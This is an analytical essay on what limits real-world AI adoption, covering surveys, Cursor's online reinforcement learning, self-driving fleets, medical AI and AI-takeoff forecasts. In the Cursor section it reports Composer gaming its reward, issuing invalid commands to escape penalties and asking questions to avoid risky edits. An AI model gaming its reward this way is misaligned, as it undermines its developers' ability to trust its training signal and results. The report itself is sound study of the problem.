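In Canada's survey, few firms without plans to use AI blamed either capability or barriers to deployment. *Analysis on expected use of artificial intelligence by businesses in Canada* (Bryan, Sood and Johnston, 2025) reports 9,494 responses from July and August 2025. Among firms with no plans to use AI, 78.1% called it irrelevant to their products, 7.6% thought it was not mature enough, 2.2% cited laws and 1.5% had been disappointed by earlier use. If the firms that called AI irrelevant gave no other reason, about 35% of the rest thought it immature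 and 10% cited laws. This suggests that capability is a bigger obstacle than regulation, but most of these firms had probably never tested an agent.

ESRI, an Irish research institute, found that firms were less likely to adopt AI mainly because they had a limited understanding of its benefits and knew too little about how well it works. This resembles a verification limit, except that the evidence may exist but not have reached the firm.

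### How the answer follows the respondent

Vendors tend to attribute the problem to the customer. *The Deployment Wall* argues that companies fail to benefit from AI because of their own data, access rules and working habits. This is one person's argument, not a survey, and its author works at HCLTech, a technology services company that sells help with deployment, so we would expect this emphasis.

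| Who answers | Obstacle they name | What they may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Developers, in Pan and colleagues and Lyu and colleagues | Reliability and evaluation | Budgets, liability and office politics |
| Executives, in Deloitte-HKU | Organisation, culture and execution | How often the agent makes mistakes |
| A services vendor, in *The Deployment Wall* | The customer's systems and habits | Tasks that no current model does well enough |
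| Firms with no plans to use AI, in Bonney and colleagues | AI is not applicable | What current AI can do |

People mostly name the part of the problem they work on, so an answer that is unusual for someone's job is more informative than a typical one. Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of engineers would name reliability if capability were the limit, and 60% would name it even if deployment were. If the two limits start out equally likely, an engineer who names reliability raises the probability of a capability limit from 50% to 57%, while one who blames the organisation raises the probability of a deployment limit from 50% to 67%. By the same reasoning, the 39% of executives who blamed technology deserve more attention than the 50% who blamed culture.

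### How "integration", "trust" and "data quality" can hide a capability limit

A more capable system would need less integration, trust and data quality, though managers usually count all three as deployment problems. New employees also have to deal with old software, contradictory documents and colleagues who don't reply to emails. They cope by asking questions, noticing when a file is out of date and learning which records to believe. If an agent can't do a job until the company cleans up its data, but a competent new employee can, the agent lacks an ability that the job requires.

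The companies that Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues studied kept requirements, code and regulations in separate systems. One participant thought it unfair to compare agents with developers, because the agents did not have all the information. That objection is fair if nobody gave the agent access. If the agent had access but could not find the relevant document or process enough of it at once, the problem was the agent's capability. The study found both problems. It also found companies that kept confidential data on their own machines and therefore had to use smaller, weaker models, so a deployment rule limited the capability available to them.

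"Lack of trust" is similarly ambiguous when a survey offers it as a single answer. Staff may distrust an agent because it often makes mistakes (a capability limit), because nobody has measured how often it does (a verification limit), or because they dislike working with a machine (a deployment limit).

Even "a lack of quick wins" can come from unreliable software. Suppose a task takes a person 60 minutes, and checking an agent's attempt takes 20. If the person has to redo every failed attempt, the average time per task is:

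time per task = 20 + (1 − success rate) × 60

When the agent succeeds 40% of the time, the task takes 56 minutes, and a manager may never notice such a small saving. At a 90% success rate, it takes 26 minutes. In the first case, the manager might blame resistant staff or poor execution, although the same staff would save more than half their time with a better agent.

If a company reports that poor data or integration is holding an agent back, it could test this by giving a competent outsider exactly the files, permissions and instructions that the agent had. If the outsider succeeds, the agent's ability is at least part of the problem. If the outsider fails too, better access or better records should come first. Some obstacles, such as a file that the company forbids the agent to open, would remain however capable the agent was.

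### The Deployment Wall instrument

*The Deployment Wall* (August 2026) also offers a diagnostic tool, the "Seam Index", which scores an AI platform from 0 to 12 on six sources of friction: data, identity and access, security and compliance, governance, change management, and cost. A platform gets 2 points for each source it handles by itself, 1 if it helps and 0 if the customer must do the work. A group from different departments assigns the scores and must cite a document for each, such as a contract term or an architecture diagram.

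This could be a useful checklist for buyers, but nobody has validated it. The paper describes itself as conceptual, labels several of its figures as illustrative and leaves its predictions for others to test. It reports no trial showing that two groups would give a platform the same score, or that high-scoring platforms succeed more often.

The Seam Index also cannot show that a model is not good enough, because none of its six scores measures how well the model does the task. A platform could score 12 and still get half of an insurer's claims wrong. According to the paper, the index measures "friction removed, not fitness for a specific task", and buyers should judge fitness separately. The index is a reasonable way to choose between platforms, but using it as evidence that deployment is the obstacle is circular, because it measures only deployment obstacles.

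The paper's other model has a similar weakness, because an overall success rate can't show where projects fail. It divides a project into six stages, from choosing an AI model to making money. With moderate losses at each stage, it reproduces the roughly 5% success rate that Project NANDA reported for companies' AI pilots. If 61% of projects pass each stage, about 5% do reach the end. But the result would be the same if 95% failed at the first stage because the AI couldn't do the work, and the rest passed every stage.

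The paper's main example is a global bank that built an impressive compliance assistant in a weekend, then spent nine months and about $2 million trying to connect it to access controls and old, scattered data before giving up. This is good evidence that integration problems can stop a project. According to the paper, the capability existed "on day two", but the paper gives no accuracy figures, and a weekend demonstration is little evidence of how well the assistant would handle a bank's full range of cases.

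One of the paper's proposed tests is whether a platform's Seam Index predicts success better than its model's benchmark rank. A positive result would help buyers, but it would not show whether capability or deployment is the limit. If all the leading models were too unreliable for a task, their ranking would not predict success, even though capability would be the limit.

### Forecasts and the record of self-driving

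Surveys can also collect predictions about when something will happen, which can later be checked. TechInformed describes a working paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis that compares firms' expected AI use with their actual use six months later. In the third quarter of 2023, firms expected the share using AI to grow by more than 25%, but it grew by 14%. In late 2025, just over 20% expected to be using AI within six months, and by the second quarter of 2026 just over 21% were. Firms had become good at predicting their near-term AI use, perhaps because more of them had tried AI by then.

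Self-driving forecasts, including Ford's for 2021, cover longer periods and have been less accurate. But a missed date doesn't show what caused the delay. Suppose one expert expects adequate software in 2028 and permits in 2032, while another expects the reverse. Both would answer 2032 if asked when robotaxis will be common. A survey of self-driving experts should therefore ask every year when the software will be good enough and when cities will allow robotaxis. If only the software date keeps slipping, capability is more likely than deployment to be the limit.

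### Questions that would separate the limits

A better survey would ask respondents to imagine one obstacle gone, as some researchers already do. Pan and colleagues asked developers who had compared their agent with an alternative which they would choose "if it were entirely up to you", and 83% chose the agent (probably 10 people out of 12, judging by the percentages). The answers set aside management's objections but don't show whether the agent could work alone.

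For *AI Adoption Across Mission-Driven Organizations* (2026), Ali, Ahmed and colleagues interviewed 15 people at environmental, humanitarian and development organisations between March and May 2025. They asked participants what they would try first with unlimited resources, and distinguished organisations that couldn't afford a use of AI from those that had rejected it on principle. Some participants said that the need to stay neutral or keep a community's trust could rule out AI even where it was efficient, an objection that more accurate software would not remove.

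Researchers would learn more from two questions about a specific task than from a list of barriers: "If you got approval tomorrow, would you use the agent unsupervised?" and "If the agent never made mistakes, what would still stop you from using it?"

| Would use it unsupervised if approved | If it never erred | Likely limit |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Something would still stop us | Deployment |
| No | Nothing would stop us | Capability or verification |
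| No | Something would still stop us | Both kinds at once |
| Yes | Nothing would stop us | The approver demands higher performance than the user does |

The survey should also ask anyone who answers "no" to the first question how often the agent fails. A measured error rate that is too high indicates a capability limit, while "we don't know" indicates a verification limit. The survey should put the same questions about the same agent to an engineer, a manager and a risk officer at the same company. If all three agree, their answer is much stronger evidence than any of the surveys above.

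If capability is the limit, people who check an agent's work should find frequent errors and would refuse to let it work alone even if they were allowed to. If deployment is the limit, they should be ready to stop checking, but lawyers, budgets or habits prevent it. Existing surveys mostly show developers who keep checking and say they lack good tests. If we assume that this pattern has a probability of 80% under a verification limit, 40% under a capability limit and 20% under a deployment limit, and that the three limits start out equally likely, the probability of a verification limit rises to 57%, while capability falls to 29% and deployment to 14%. The executives' answers would raise the figure for deployment only slightly. The Census answers hardly change any of the three, because most of the responding firms had no agent to judge.

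## Code completion and car fleets, where use improves the system

Some AI systems improve because people use them. If a rule, a high price or a cautious manager keeps such a system out of use, its developer loses the data that would have made it better. The system is then capability-limited, because it falls short of the required performance, but partly as a result of the barrier to deployment. Asking a firm whether it would let an agent work unsupervised if approval came tomorrow leaves out this effect, because the question assumes that the agent's ability is fixed.

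### How Cursor trains on its users' choices

Cursor, the code editor that developers mostly used in METR's first trial, has a feature called Tab that predicts a programmer's next edit. The programmer accepts a suggestion by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, reported in September 2025 that Tab handled over 400 million requests a day. They explain how Cursor trains the model on users' responses by *reinforcement learning*, which makes an output more likely if it earned a high score (the *reward*) and less likely if it earned a low one. The loop has five steps:

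1. Cursor releases a version of the model to its users.
2. Whenever a user types or moves the cursor, the model either shows a suggestion or shows nothing.
3. Cursor records whether the user accepts each suggestion, and converts the result into a reward.
4. Training adjusts the model to earn a higher average reward.
5. Cursor releases the adjusted model and starts again.

Releasing a version and collecting the data for the next step takes 1.5 to 2 hours. In the company's simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the user has a probability *p* of accepting, then:

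average reward for showing a suggestion = 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

The average reward is 0.15 for showing a suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance and -0.15 for one with a 10% chance. The model therefore maximizes its reward by showing only suggestions with at least a 25% chance of acceptance. The real reward also depends on a suggestion's length and on jumps to other parts of the code.

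Cursor can't keep training on one large batch of old responses, because training changes the model's suggestions and the records show only how users responded to the old ones. Each round of training therefore needs a new release, and a rule against releasing the model would stop this kind of learning. Records from shadow mode in cars have a similar gap.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The number of accepted suggestions therefore rose by only about 1% (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so the model improved mostly by making fewer suggestions that users would reject. For example, if users had accepted 25 of every 100 old suggestions (an illustrative figure), they would now accept about 25 of 79, and rejections would fall from 75 to 54.

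### What users' reactions can and can't teach

Cursor later applied the method to Composer, its coding agent. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues write in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company can release an improved version as often as every five hours, after checking it against a set of tests. When Cursor compared versions on live users, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%.

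Training on users' reactions also produced behaviour that raised the reward without helping anyone. Cursor at first discarded examples in which Composer issued an invalid command. Composer could therefore avoid the penalty on a task it was likely to fail by issuing an invalid command, and training encouraged this. At another point, Composer avoided risky edits by asking questions, because it wasn't penalised for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed both problems and changed the reward.

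A user's approval is also an imperfect sign of good code, since programmers may accept a suggestion and then delete it. GitHub's *The road to better completions* therefore reports how much accepted text users keep. With a new model, that figure rose by 20% and the acceptance rate rose by 12%.

Even at Cursor, learning from use seems to add a fairly small improvement to a model already trained in other ways. Composer trains mainly in simulated coding environments, which can be made realistic because a computer is easy to simulate. The programmer giving the instructions is much harder to simulate, so real use helps most there. A ban on release might have worsened Composer's results on these measures by a few percent while leaving most of its coding ability intact.

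The loop may also slow down as agents take on bigger jobs. Composer usually gets a response within an hour of suggesting an edit. An agent that works alone for several hours will get fewer responses, though each will be about a finished piece of work.

### A pilot too small to learn from

Learning from use matters more when a system needs a lot of experience that it can't get elsewhere. Suppose a self-driving car's error rate falls with the square root of the distance its fleet has driven:

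error now / error at the start = √(miles at the start / miles now)

Cutting errors tenfold then takes 100 times the experience. A company with 1 million miles has to reach 100 million. The table shows how long that takes for three sizes of pilot. (All the figures are illustrative.)

| Miles driven per year | Error after 1 year | Error after 10 years | Time to cut errors tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
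| 1 million | 71% of the original | 30% | 99 years |
| 10 million | 30% | 10% | 10 years |
| 100 million | 10% | 3% | 1 year |

If a regulator caps the pilot at 1 million miles a year, the software will improve by less than 5% in its tenth year. An outsider would see poor results and almost no progress and conclude, correctly, that the technology had stalled, but the cap would have caused the stall. If the regulator then dropped the cap, customers might still reject the cars in the first month but be happy with them a year later. A test based on imagining a barrier removed therefore has to include how long to wait.

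A cap also has benefits. Suppose the car begins with 10 crashes per million miles, compared with about four for human drivers. Under the same formula, its crash rate would fall to theirs after 6.25 million miles. By then it would have had about 30 crashes, compared with 21 for human drivers over the same distance. Without the cap, those nine extra crashes would happen in less than three weeks instead of over five years. By 100 million miles the car would have had 180 crashes since the start, compared with 396 for human drivers, so the large pilot would far more than make up for its early extra crashes. But a regulator can't know beforehand that errors will fall this way.

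The result depends heavily on the formula. If error fell with the fourth root of experience, cutting it tenfold would take 10,000 times as many miles, or a century at 100 million miles a year. Error may also stop falling at some level, however much more of the same experience is added. If that level is 20% of today's error, even the largest pilot won't achieve a tenfold cut.

RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) argues for early deployment partly because cars in widespread use would learn much faster than small test fleets, which gather miles slowly. In one scenario, putting cars on sale in 2020, when they were 10% safer than human drivers, saved 1.1 million American lives by 2070, while waiting until 2040 for nearly perfect cars saved 580,000. In *The Enemy of Good*, Kalra and Groves (2017) found that waiting could save about as many lives only if cars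 improved rapidly without widespread deployment, which they considered implausible.

Waymo has since come close to doing that. IIHS found a 68% reduction in crashes over Waymo's first 50 million driverless miles, a tiny share of American driving. Kalra and Groves had used 75% and 90% as their standards for nearly perfect cars, although their model counted deaths rather than crashes. Waymo's cars needed some use to get this far, but much less than RAND's researchers expected.

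### Tesla's miles and Waymo's miles

Tesla's cars had driven far more miles than Waymo's, yet Tesla was not first, which suggests that the amount of driving is not what matters most. Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI, said in February 2020 that customers had driven almost three billion miles with Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, according to Inverse. Waymo had about 20 million autonomous miles at the time, judging by figures in Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*. Fridman, in *Tesla Vehicle Deliveries and Autopilot Mileage Statistics*, estimated that all Tesla vehicles had driven 22.5 billion miles, including miles driven without Autopilot, which is over 1,000 times Waymo's total.

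Yet Waymo began testing cars with nobody in the driver's seat in November 2017, after just 3.5 million autonomous miles (Waymo, 2017). It opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in October 2020. Tesla's first rides without a safety monitor came more than five years later. With 150 times the miles, Tesla would have had about a twelfth of Waymo's error rate under the square-root formula.

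Elon Musk's mileage targets have been a poor guide too. He once expected regulators around the world to approve self-driving after about 6 billion miles, and in January 2026 he said safe unsupervised driving would require roughly 10 billion. Tesla's customers passed 10 billion miles by May, according to Electrek's *Tesla reaches 10 billion FSD miles* (2026), but still had to supervise their cars.

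Electrek also reports that Tesla's Austin robotaxis had 14 federally reported crashes in about 800,000 miles up to February 2026, or 17.5 per million miles. Jang's figure for Waymo in four cities was 5.6 per million. Because 14 crashes is a small sample, Tesla's true rate could be anywhere from about 10 to 29, and the two companies drove on different streets. But nearly all the Tesla cars had a monitor on board, which should have made their record look better. Tesla's software was evidently no safer than Waymo's, even after billions of supervised miles.

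### Why some miles teach more than others

Most driving is uneventful. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025), Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues at Waymo note that ordinary behaviour such as driving straight dominates their data. They trained 84 models to predict how road users would move, using 5.6 million miles of driving by Waymo's safety drivers. By late April 2026, Tesla's customers were covering that distance with Full Self-Driving in less than five hours.

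The models' errors fell predictably as the researchers increased computing power, model size and data together, and the larger models also failed less often in simulated driving. But the error curve was flattening, and a formula that included a minimum error fitted it better. Baniodeh and colleagues suspect that this minimum came from limited data, overlapping examples and simplified scene descriptions, so it may not be permanent.

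Other research also finds diminishing returns. In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026), a model that learned by imitating drivers improved little after about 20,000 scenes. *DriveVLA-W0* (2025) cites a study in which gains were roughly log-linear, meaning each tenfold increase in data produced a similar improvement. If that pattern holds, going from 1 billion miles to 10 billion helps only about as much as going from 10 million to 100 million.

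A huge fleet should be most valuable for recording rare events. Something that happens once per 10 million miles will occur about 1,000 times in 10 billion miles, but only twice in 20 million. Tesla's fleet gives it an advantage here if the company can find and keep those recordings. But when a human takes over, nobody can tell from the recording what would have happened if the software had kept driving, and shadow mode has the same counterfactual problem.

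The usefulness of a mile of data also depends on whose driving it records. Baniodeh and colleagues tested whether a model could learn to drive from the movements of surrounding traffic. Ten miles of watching other road users were as useful for training as two or three miles of a safety driver's demonstrations. A company could therefore gather some useful data in a city before it had permission to operate there without drivers. But all the data came from Waymo's own sensors, so recordings from other sources might be less useful.

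### Sensors and simulation

The comparison between Tesla and Waymo can't isolate the effect of data, because their cars differ in other ways. Tesla relies on cameras, while Waymo adds radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser light. Waymo also uses detailed maps and a separate safety system that checks each planned path. Srikanth Thirumalai, who leads Waymo's onboard software, argues in Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) that cameras alone aren't enough for safe driverless service at scale. Radar can detect objects through heavy rain or fog, and training on more miles can't make up for what cameras don't record. But Thirumalai is defending Waymo's design against its competitors'. Tesla has since removed its safety monitors in Austin, so cameras are enough to run at least a limited service, though it's still unknown whether they are enough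 to match Waymo's safety.

With simulation, learning depends less on permission to drive. Waymo's cars have driven tens of billions of simulated miles, in which other traffic reacts to what the car does. Engineers can simulate a car cutting across three freeway lanes as often as they like, without waiting for it to happen or endangering anyone. A company under a strict cap can keep improving its system as long as its simulator is realistic.

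Thirumalai nevertheless insists that a system also needs "the uncompromising experience of driving without a human in the car" (quoted in Lambert, 2026, *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving*). Waymo's early history supports this only in part. Waymo's *Sharing our safety framework for fully autonomous operations* (2020) covers 6.1 million miles driven with a human operator in Arizona in 2019, but only 65,000 driverless miles there up to September 2020. The software must have learned most of what it needed for the Phoenix launch from supervised driving and simulation. Driverless operation later exposed other problems, such as the surge in requests for remote help during the San Francisco power cut.

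Tesla's robotaxis now provide a test of this idea. They had driven 1 million unsupervised miles by early September 2026 (Dow, 2026, *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles*). By October, their best week was 558,000 miles, compared with Waymo's spring average of 3.9 million a week (Lambert, 2026, *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*). If unsupervised driving improves the system in ways that supervised driving can't, Tesla's crash rate on the same streets should fall unusually fast over the coming months. A flat rate would suggest another cause, perhaps the sensors.

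### Frozen models in hospitals

Medical AI rarely improves through use in this way. In the United States, a retrained model generally needs new approval, so vendors often leave a cleared model unchanged. Hospitals can also be slow to replace old versions, as they were with Epic's first sepsis model.

Hospitals also learn late whether the software was right. A mammography model could learn most about what it misses from interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. But the AI-supported half of the MASAI trial had only one for every 650 women, and some took two years to appear. If another hospital finds the cancer, the one that did the screening may never find out. Cursor's Tab, by contrast, handles 25 to 33 million requests during a single round of training.

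A vendor could train its model on radiologists' corrections, which arrive within minutes. But the model would then learn to match radiologists' readings, including those that miss a cancer.

A frozen model can't learn from use, but it is easier to verify. A trial's results apply only to the version of the software that researchers tested, and a new version can be worse, as Waymo's school-bus update was.

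Letting AI read scans alone would probably do little to speed up its learning. Radiologists produce scans and diagnoses every day with or without AI, so developers can train AI on old scans if hospitals link them to later diagnoses. Developers lack access to those linked records, and removing the requirement for a doctor's signature wouldn't provide it.

### What lifting a barrier would change

After a barrier to deployment falls, errors should start to fall faster within a few rounds of feedback if the barrier was holding capability back, and stay on their earlier trend if capability is the limit regardless of use. Tesla's long wait is perhaps five times as likely if something other than a shortage of supervised miles was holding its software back as it is if that shortage was the main limit, which lowers the probability that it was from 50% to 17%. The wait is not evidence about driverless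 miles, which Tesla has only recently begun to collect in quantity. Cursor's results are perhaps three times as likely if user feedback improves its model as they are if it doesn't, which raises the probability that it does from 50% to 75%, although the improvement may be small.

When use improves a system, the limit that applies can change from one year to the next. It is better to ask what would happen to capability, and how soon, if the barrier to deployment disappeared. The answer depends on how much useful data the barrier blocks, how quickly errors fall with more data, and how long each round of feedback takes. If the car company with a 1-million-mile cap moved to 100 million miles a year, its errors would fall tenfold within a year under the square-root formula, but only by about two-thirds under the fourth-root one. Letting mammography software work alone would probably change its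 accuracy very little in the first two years, because many of the cancers it missed would not yet have been found.

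## What each diagnosis implies for forecasts of AI takeoff

Forecasters of AI takeoff want to know how long AI takes to *cross the human range* at a task, from matching beginners to beating the best experts. In a field where AI has lagged, the length of the lag equals this crossing time only if limited capability caused the whole lag. The long, public histories of these fields may therefore be less useful as data than they look.

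### Two explanations of a ten-year lag

Suppose AI matched beginners in some field in 2016, but employers did not hand the work over to it until 2026. (The figures in this example are illustrative.) If capability was the limit, AI took ten years to cross the human range. If deployment was the limit, AI may have crossed in three years and then gone unused for seven. A forecaster who gives a capability limit a probability of 60% gets:

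expected crossing time = 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 3 = 7.2 years

The crossing takes about three years if deployment is the limit and about ten if capability is. A government that planned to be ready in 7.2 years, the average, would be about four years late in the first case and nearly three years early in the second. The 40% chance of a three-year crossing matters most to anyone who needs time to prepare, and the average doesn't show it.

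The expected crossing time also depends on whether the forecaster averages times or speeds. Averaging the times gives 7.2 years. AI crosses a tenth of the range per year if capability is the limit and a third if deployment is, so the average speed is 0.19 of the range per year, which implies a crossing time of 5.2 years. It is safer to keep the two scenarios separate and change their weights as new evidence arrives. For example, evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4 to 1 for a deployment limit would lower the probability of a capability limit from 60% to 27% and the expected crossing time from 7.2 to 4.9 years.

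The diagnosis affects forecasts of ability and forecasts of use differently. The table applies the same history to a second field, where AI matches beginners in 2027.

| Limit | AI beats the best experts | Employers hand over the work | Years of unused ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 2037 | 2037 | 0 |
| Deployment | 2030 | 2037 | 7 |

Employers hand over the work in 2037 in both rows, so which row is right might not matter to a forecaster interested only in jobs, but it would matter a great deal to someone worried about what AI can do. In the second row, AI is better than any expert for seven years and keeps improving, while employment figures show nothing unusual. If the barrier then fell, employers would get a system far more capable than the one they first turned down, and the field could change suddenly.

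Real fields can fall between these extremes. For example, AI might take six years to cross and then go undeployed for another four. Past lags may also overstate future crossing times, because much of the progress in the 2010s came from narrow programs, and today's general-purpose models improve faster.

### The dispute over adoption speed

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI to spread slowly, as earlier technologies did. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk based on their joint work, Narayanan separates invention, innovation and diffusion. Invention produces capabilities, such as large language models. Innovation turns them into products, such as an AI code editor. Diffusion begins with early adopters, such as individuals who build simple apps with AI, and continues as people adapt to the technology. Narayanan sees a big gap between models and products,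 and argues that testing a model doesn't show whether a product is useful.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review published by RAND, calls the dispute over adoption speed the "diffusion crux". Its other two cruxes are whether today's methods can reach human-level AI and how fast AI will improve after that. People who expect slow adoption point to regulatory approval, liability, and the need to reorganise firms and build robots and factories. They also cite electricity, which took decades to raise productivity measurably.

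Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues the opposite in *Situational Awareness* (2024). According to the RAND review, his argument is that highly capable systems might solve the problems that hold up their own deployment, because they could adapt to each organisation and learn on the job. Competition between firms and between countries would add pressure to adopt them.

Tom Davidson's 2023 model of takeoff speeds includes a feedback loop. AI takes over some research tasks, so research goes faster and produces better AI, which takes over more tasks. The model's inputs include how readily AI can replace researchers, how fast hardware gets cheaper and how fast training becomes more efficient. In the model, under a wide range of assumptions, only a few years separate AI that slightly speeds up research from AI that can fully replace researchers. But the RAND review warns that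 the least certain inputs, the rate and ceiling of automation, largely determine the result, and that nobody has systematically replicated the model.

Both sides can cite the same adoption figures. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, and Bengio and colleagues report that AI has spread faster than the personal computer did. But they also estimate that fewer than 10% of people in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America use AI, and Danish data showed almost no effect on the labour market up to early 2024. Narayanan and Kapoor's side can reply to the evidence of fast adoption that opening an account is not the same as reorganising a firm, and Aschenbrenner's side can reply to the evidence of slow adoption that it reveals little about far more capable systems. The RAND review concludes that this disagreement may be hard to settle gradually.

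Lagging fields can help settle it if researchers find out which obstacles caused the lag. More capable AI could write integration code, clean up records and assemble safety evidence. It could not make interval cancers appear sooner, and it might not change how juries treat a rich robotaxi company. So the delay has two parts:

adoption delay = time spent waiting + time spent on work / how much faster AI does the work

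If a seven-year delay consists of three years of waiting and four of work, AI that does the work ten times as fast cuts the delay to 3.4 years. Even more capable AI can't cut it below three years unless it also shortens the waiting. Aschenbrenner's argument is therefore most convincing where integration is the obstacle and least so where a law requires a human signature.

Forecasts also depend on how takeoff is defined. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses a measure of capability, the time between human-level AI and superintelligence. The researcher Paul Christiano uses economic output, and calls takeoff slow if the economy doubles over four years (about 19% growth a year) before it first doubles in one. If deployment limits held growth at ordinary levels while AI improved, and then disappeared all at once, the economy might skip the four-year doubling. Takeoff would then be fast by Christiano's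 definition because adoption had been slow.

### AI research inside the labs

AI research may be the field that matters most for takeoff, and few of the usual barriers to deployment apply there. A lab can use its own model in its own research without a regulator's approval, and no insurer can veto it. The required performance is also lower, because a failed experiment wastes computing time but does not injure a patient. If only rules and liability kept AI out of hospitals, its absence there would be almost no evidence about how fast AI could take over research. The RAND review describes fast progress inside labs combined with slow adoption outside, and notes that some people find this especially worrying because outsiders would see little of the progress.

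This argument works only for lags caused by rules or liability. If AI lagged in driving because it handles unfamiliar events badly, research agents may share the weakness, since research consists largely of unfamiliar problems. Labs also have their own limits, since computing power is scarce, someone has to decide whether a surprising result is real, and a company may choose to keep people involved.

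Some of the best evidence on how far this has gone comes from Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026), which found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, although AI was automating some components of the work while humans remained involved. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) adds that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. DeepMind's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Argon scored above that trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

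At Google as a whole, AI's share of new code rose from 25% in October 2024 to 50% a year later and then to 75%, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. Google also reported finishing one complex code migration six times faster than it could have a year earlier. Such gains can have a modest effect on research overall, because coding is only part of the job:

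overall speed-up = 1 / (share of time not spent coding + share spent coding / coding speed-up)

If researchers spend 40% of their time coding (an illustrative figure) and AI makes that part six times as fast, they work 1.5 times as fast overall. Even if AI wrote the code instantly, they would work only about 1.7 times as fast, because they would still have to choose experiments, wait for them to run and interpret the results.

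AI may be contributing to progress even when the index is steady. If each advance takes 20% more effort than the one before, and AI makes researchers 20% more productive over the same period, progress continues at the old rate when it would otherwise have slowed. The RAND review similarly suggests that more automation may be needed just to maintain the current pace.

In late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, was more enthusiastic. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that he called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, adds that Google released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November. Kavukcuoglu said humans would keep overseeing the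 process, and did not claim that it runs by itself.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Kavukcuoglu was describing AI that helps scientists design, train and debug models, which fits the October finding that some components are partly automated. The four models also offered different trade-offs between speed and depth, so releasing them in five weeks doesn't show that the best model's ability grew faster. But three of the four came out after Argon, and progress may have sped up since October. Each account is also biased, because a finding of rapid acceleration in a safety report could lead to demands for stricter safeguards, while the head of a lab has reason to make its progress sound impressive in a newspaper interview.

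Evidence from outside the company points the same way as the October report. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) answers "no", based on early results from InnovationEval, a test by the research group Epoch AI. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. It is METR's evaluation of public models, published the month after DeepMind's report. A verification limit may therefore be growing as the capability limit shrinks.

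Outside rules can't explain why people still contribute to 88% of DeepMind's code changes. Perhaps the AI makes too many mistakes without help, or people can't easily enough tell when it is right. The company might also want people involved regardless of the AI's ability, which would be a self-imposed deployment limit. And "steer" could mean as little as telling the AI what to build. Such a high figure is perhaps three times as likely under a capability or verification limit as under company policy alone. Starting from even odds, that makes a capability or verification limit 75% likely. DeepMind could improve on this guess by publishing how often the human's contribution changed the result.

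### Mathematics, where few barriers exist

Mathematics shows what can happen when almost nothing stands in the way of using AI. Nobody needs a licence to prove a theorem, and a wrong proof injures no one. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026), an analysis on the forum LessWrong, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Mathematicians and AI systems resolved 32 of the top 100 in six months of 2026, more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a single year was four.

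AI also went through much of the human range quickly. In July 2025, AI systems won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, matching the world's best high-school students. Sixteen months later, on 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used the company's internal models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, which mathematicians had failed to prove for more than 150 years. Counting from a few years earlier, when models could not reliably multiply numbers, the progress took longer, but still much less than ten years.

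AI progress in mathematics did not stall just below expert level, so a long lag in another field needs a more specific explanation than a general stall at that level. The cause would be either a barrier to deployment or an ability that the field requires and mathematics doesn't. This makes a deployment limit somewhat more likely in the illustrative ten-year field. A likelihood ratio of 1.5 to 1 in its favor would lower the probability of a capability limit from 60% to 50%, and the expected crossing time from 7.2 years to 6.5.

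The ratio is small because mathematics differs from most work in ways unrelated to permission. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) examines the results OpenAI released in October. OpenAI had posed about 4,000 major open problems to its model and published results on 372, or 9%. It classed 63% of these as full solutions and another 27% as solutions of special cases. Within days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal in frontier mathematics.

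A 9% success rate is very good in mathematics, where mathematicians can discard the failures, but it would be useless in a hospital. For 42% of the results, a computer had checked the complete proof in the language Lean. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the computing cost at $100 to $1,000 per result. If each failed attempt cost as much as a successful one, the cost per result including failures would be about 11 times as high, or $1,100 to $11,000, which is still cheap for a problem that experts had failed to solve. Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, raised the question of failed attempts about an earlier OpenAI release, in which the company gave a cost of under $2,000 for each solved problem but not the number of failures.

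Success on selected problems shows what AI can do at its best, but whether it can replace a radiologist or a driver depends on how rarely it fails. Even by djbinder's count, 68 of the top 100 problems remain unresolved, and nobody considers the AI a failure for that. A radiologist, however, can't choose the 9% of scans that look promising and leave the rest.

| | Mathematics | AI research | Reading scans |
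|---|---|---|---|
| Outside permission | Not needed | Not needed for a lab's internal use | Regulators and insurers decide |
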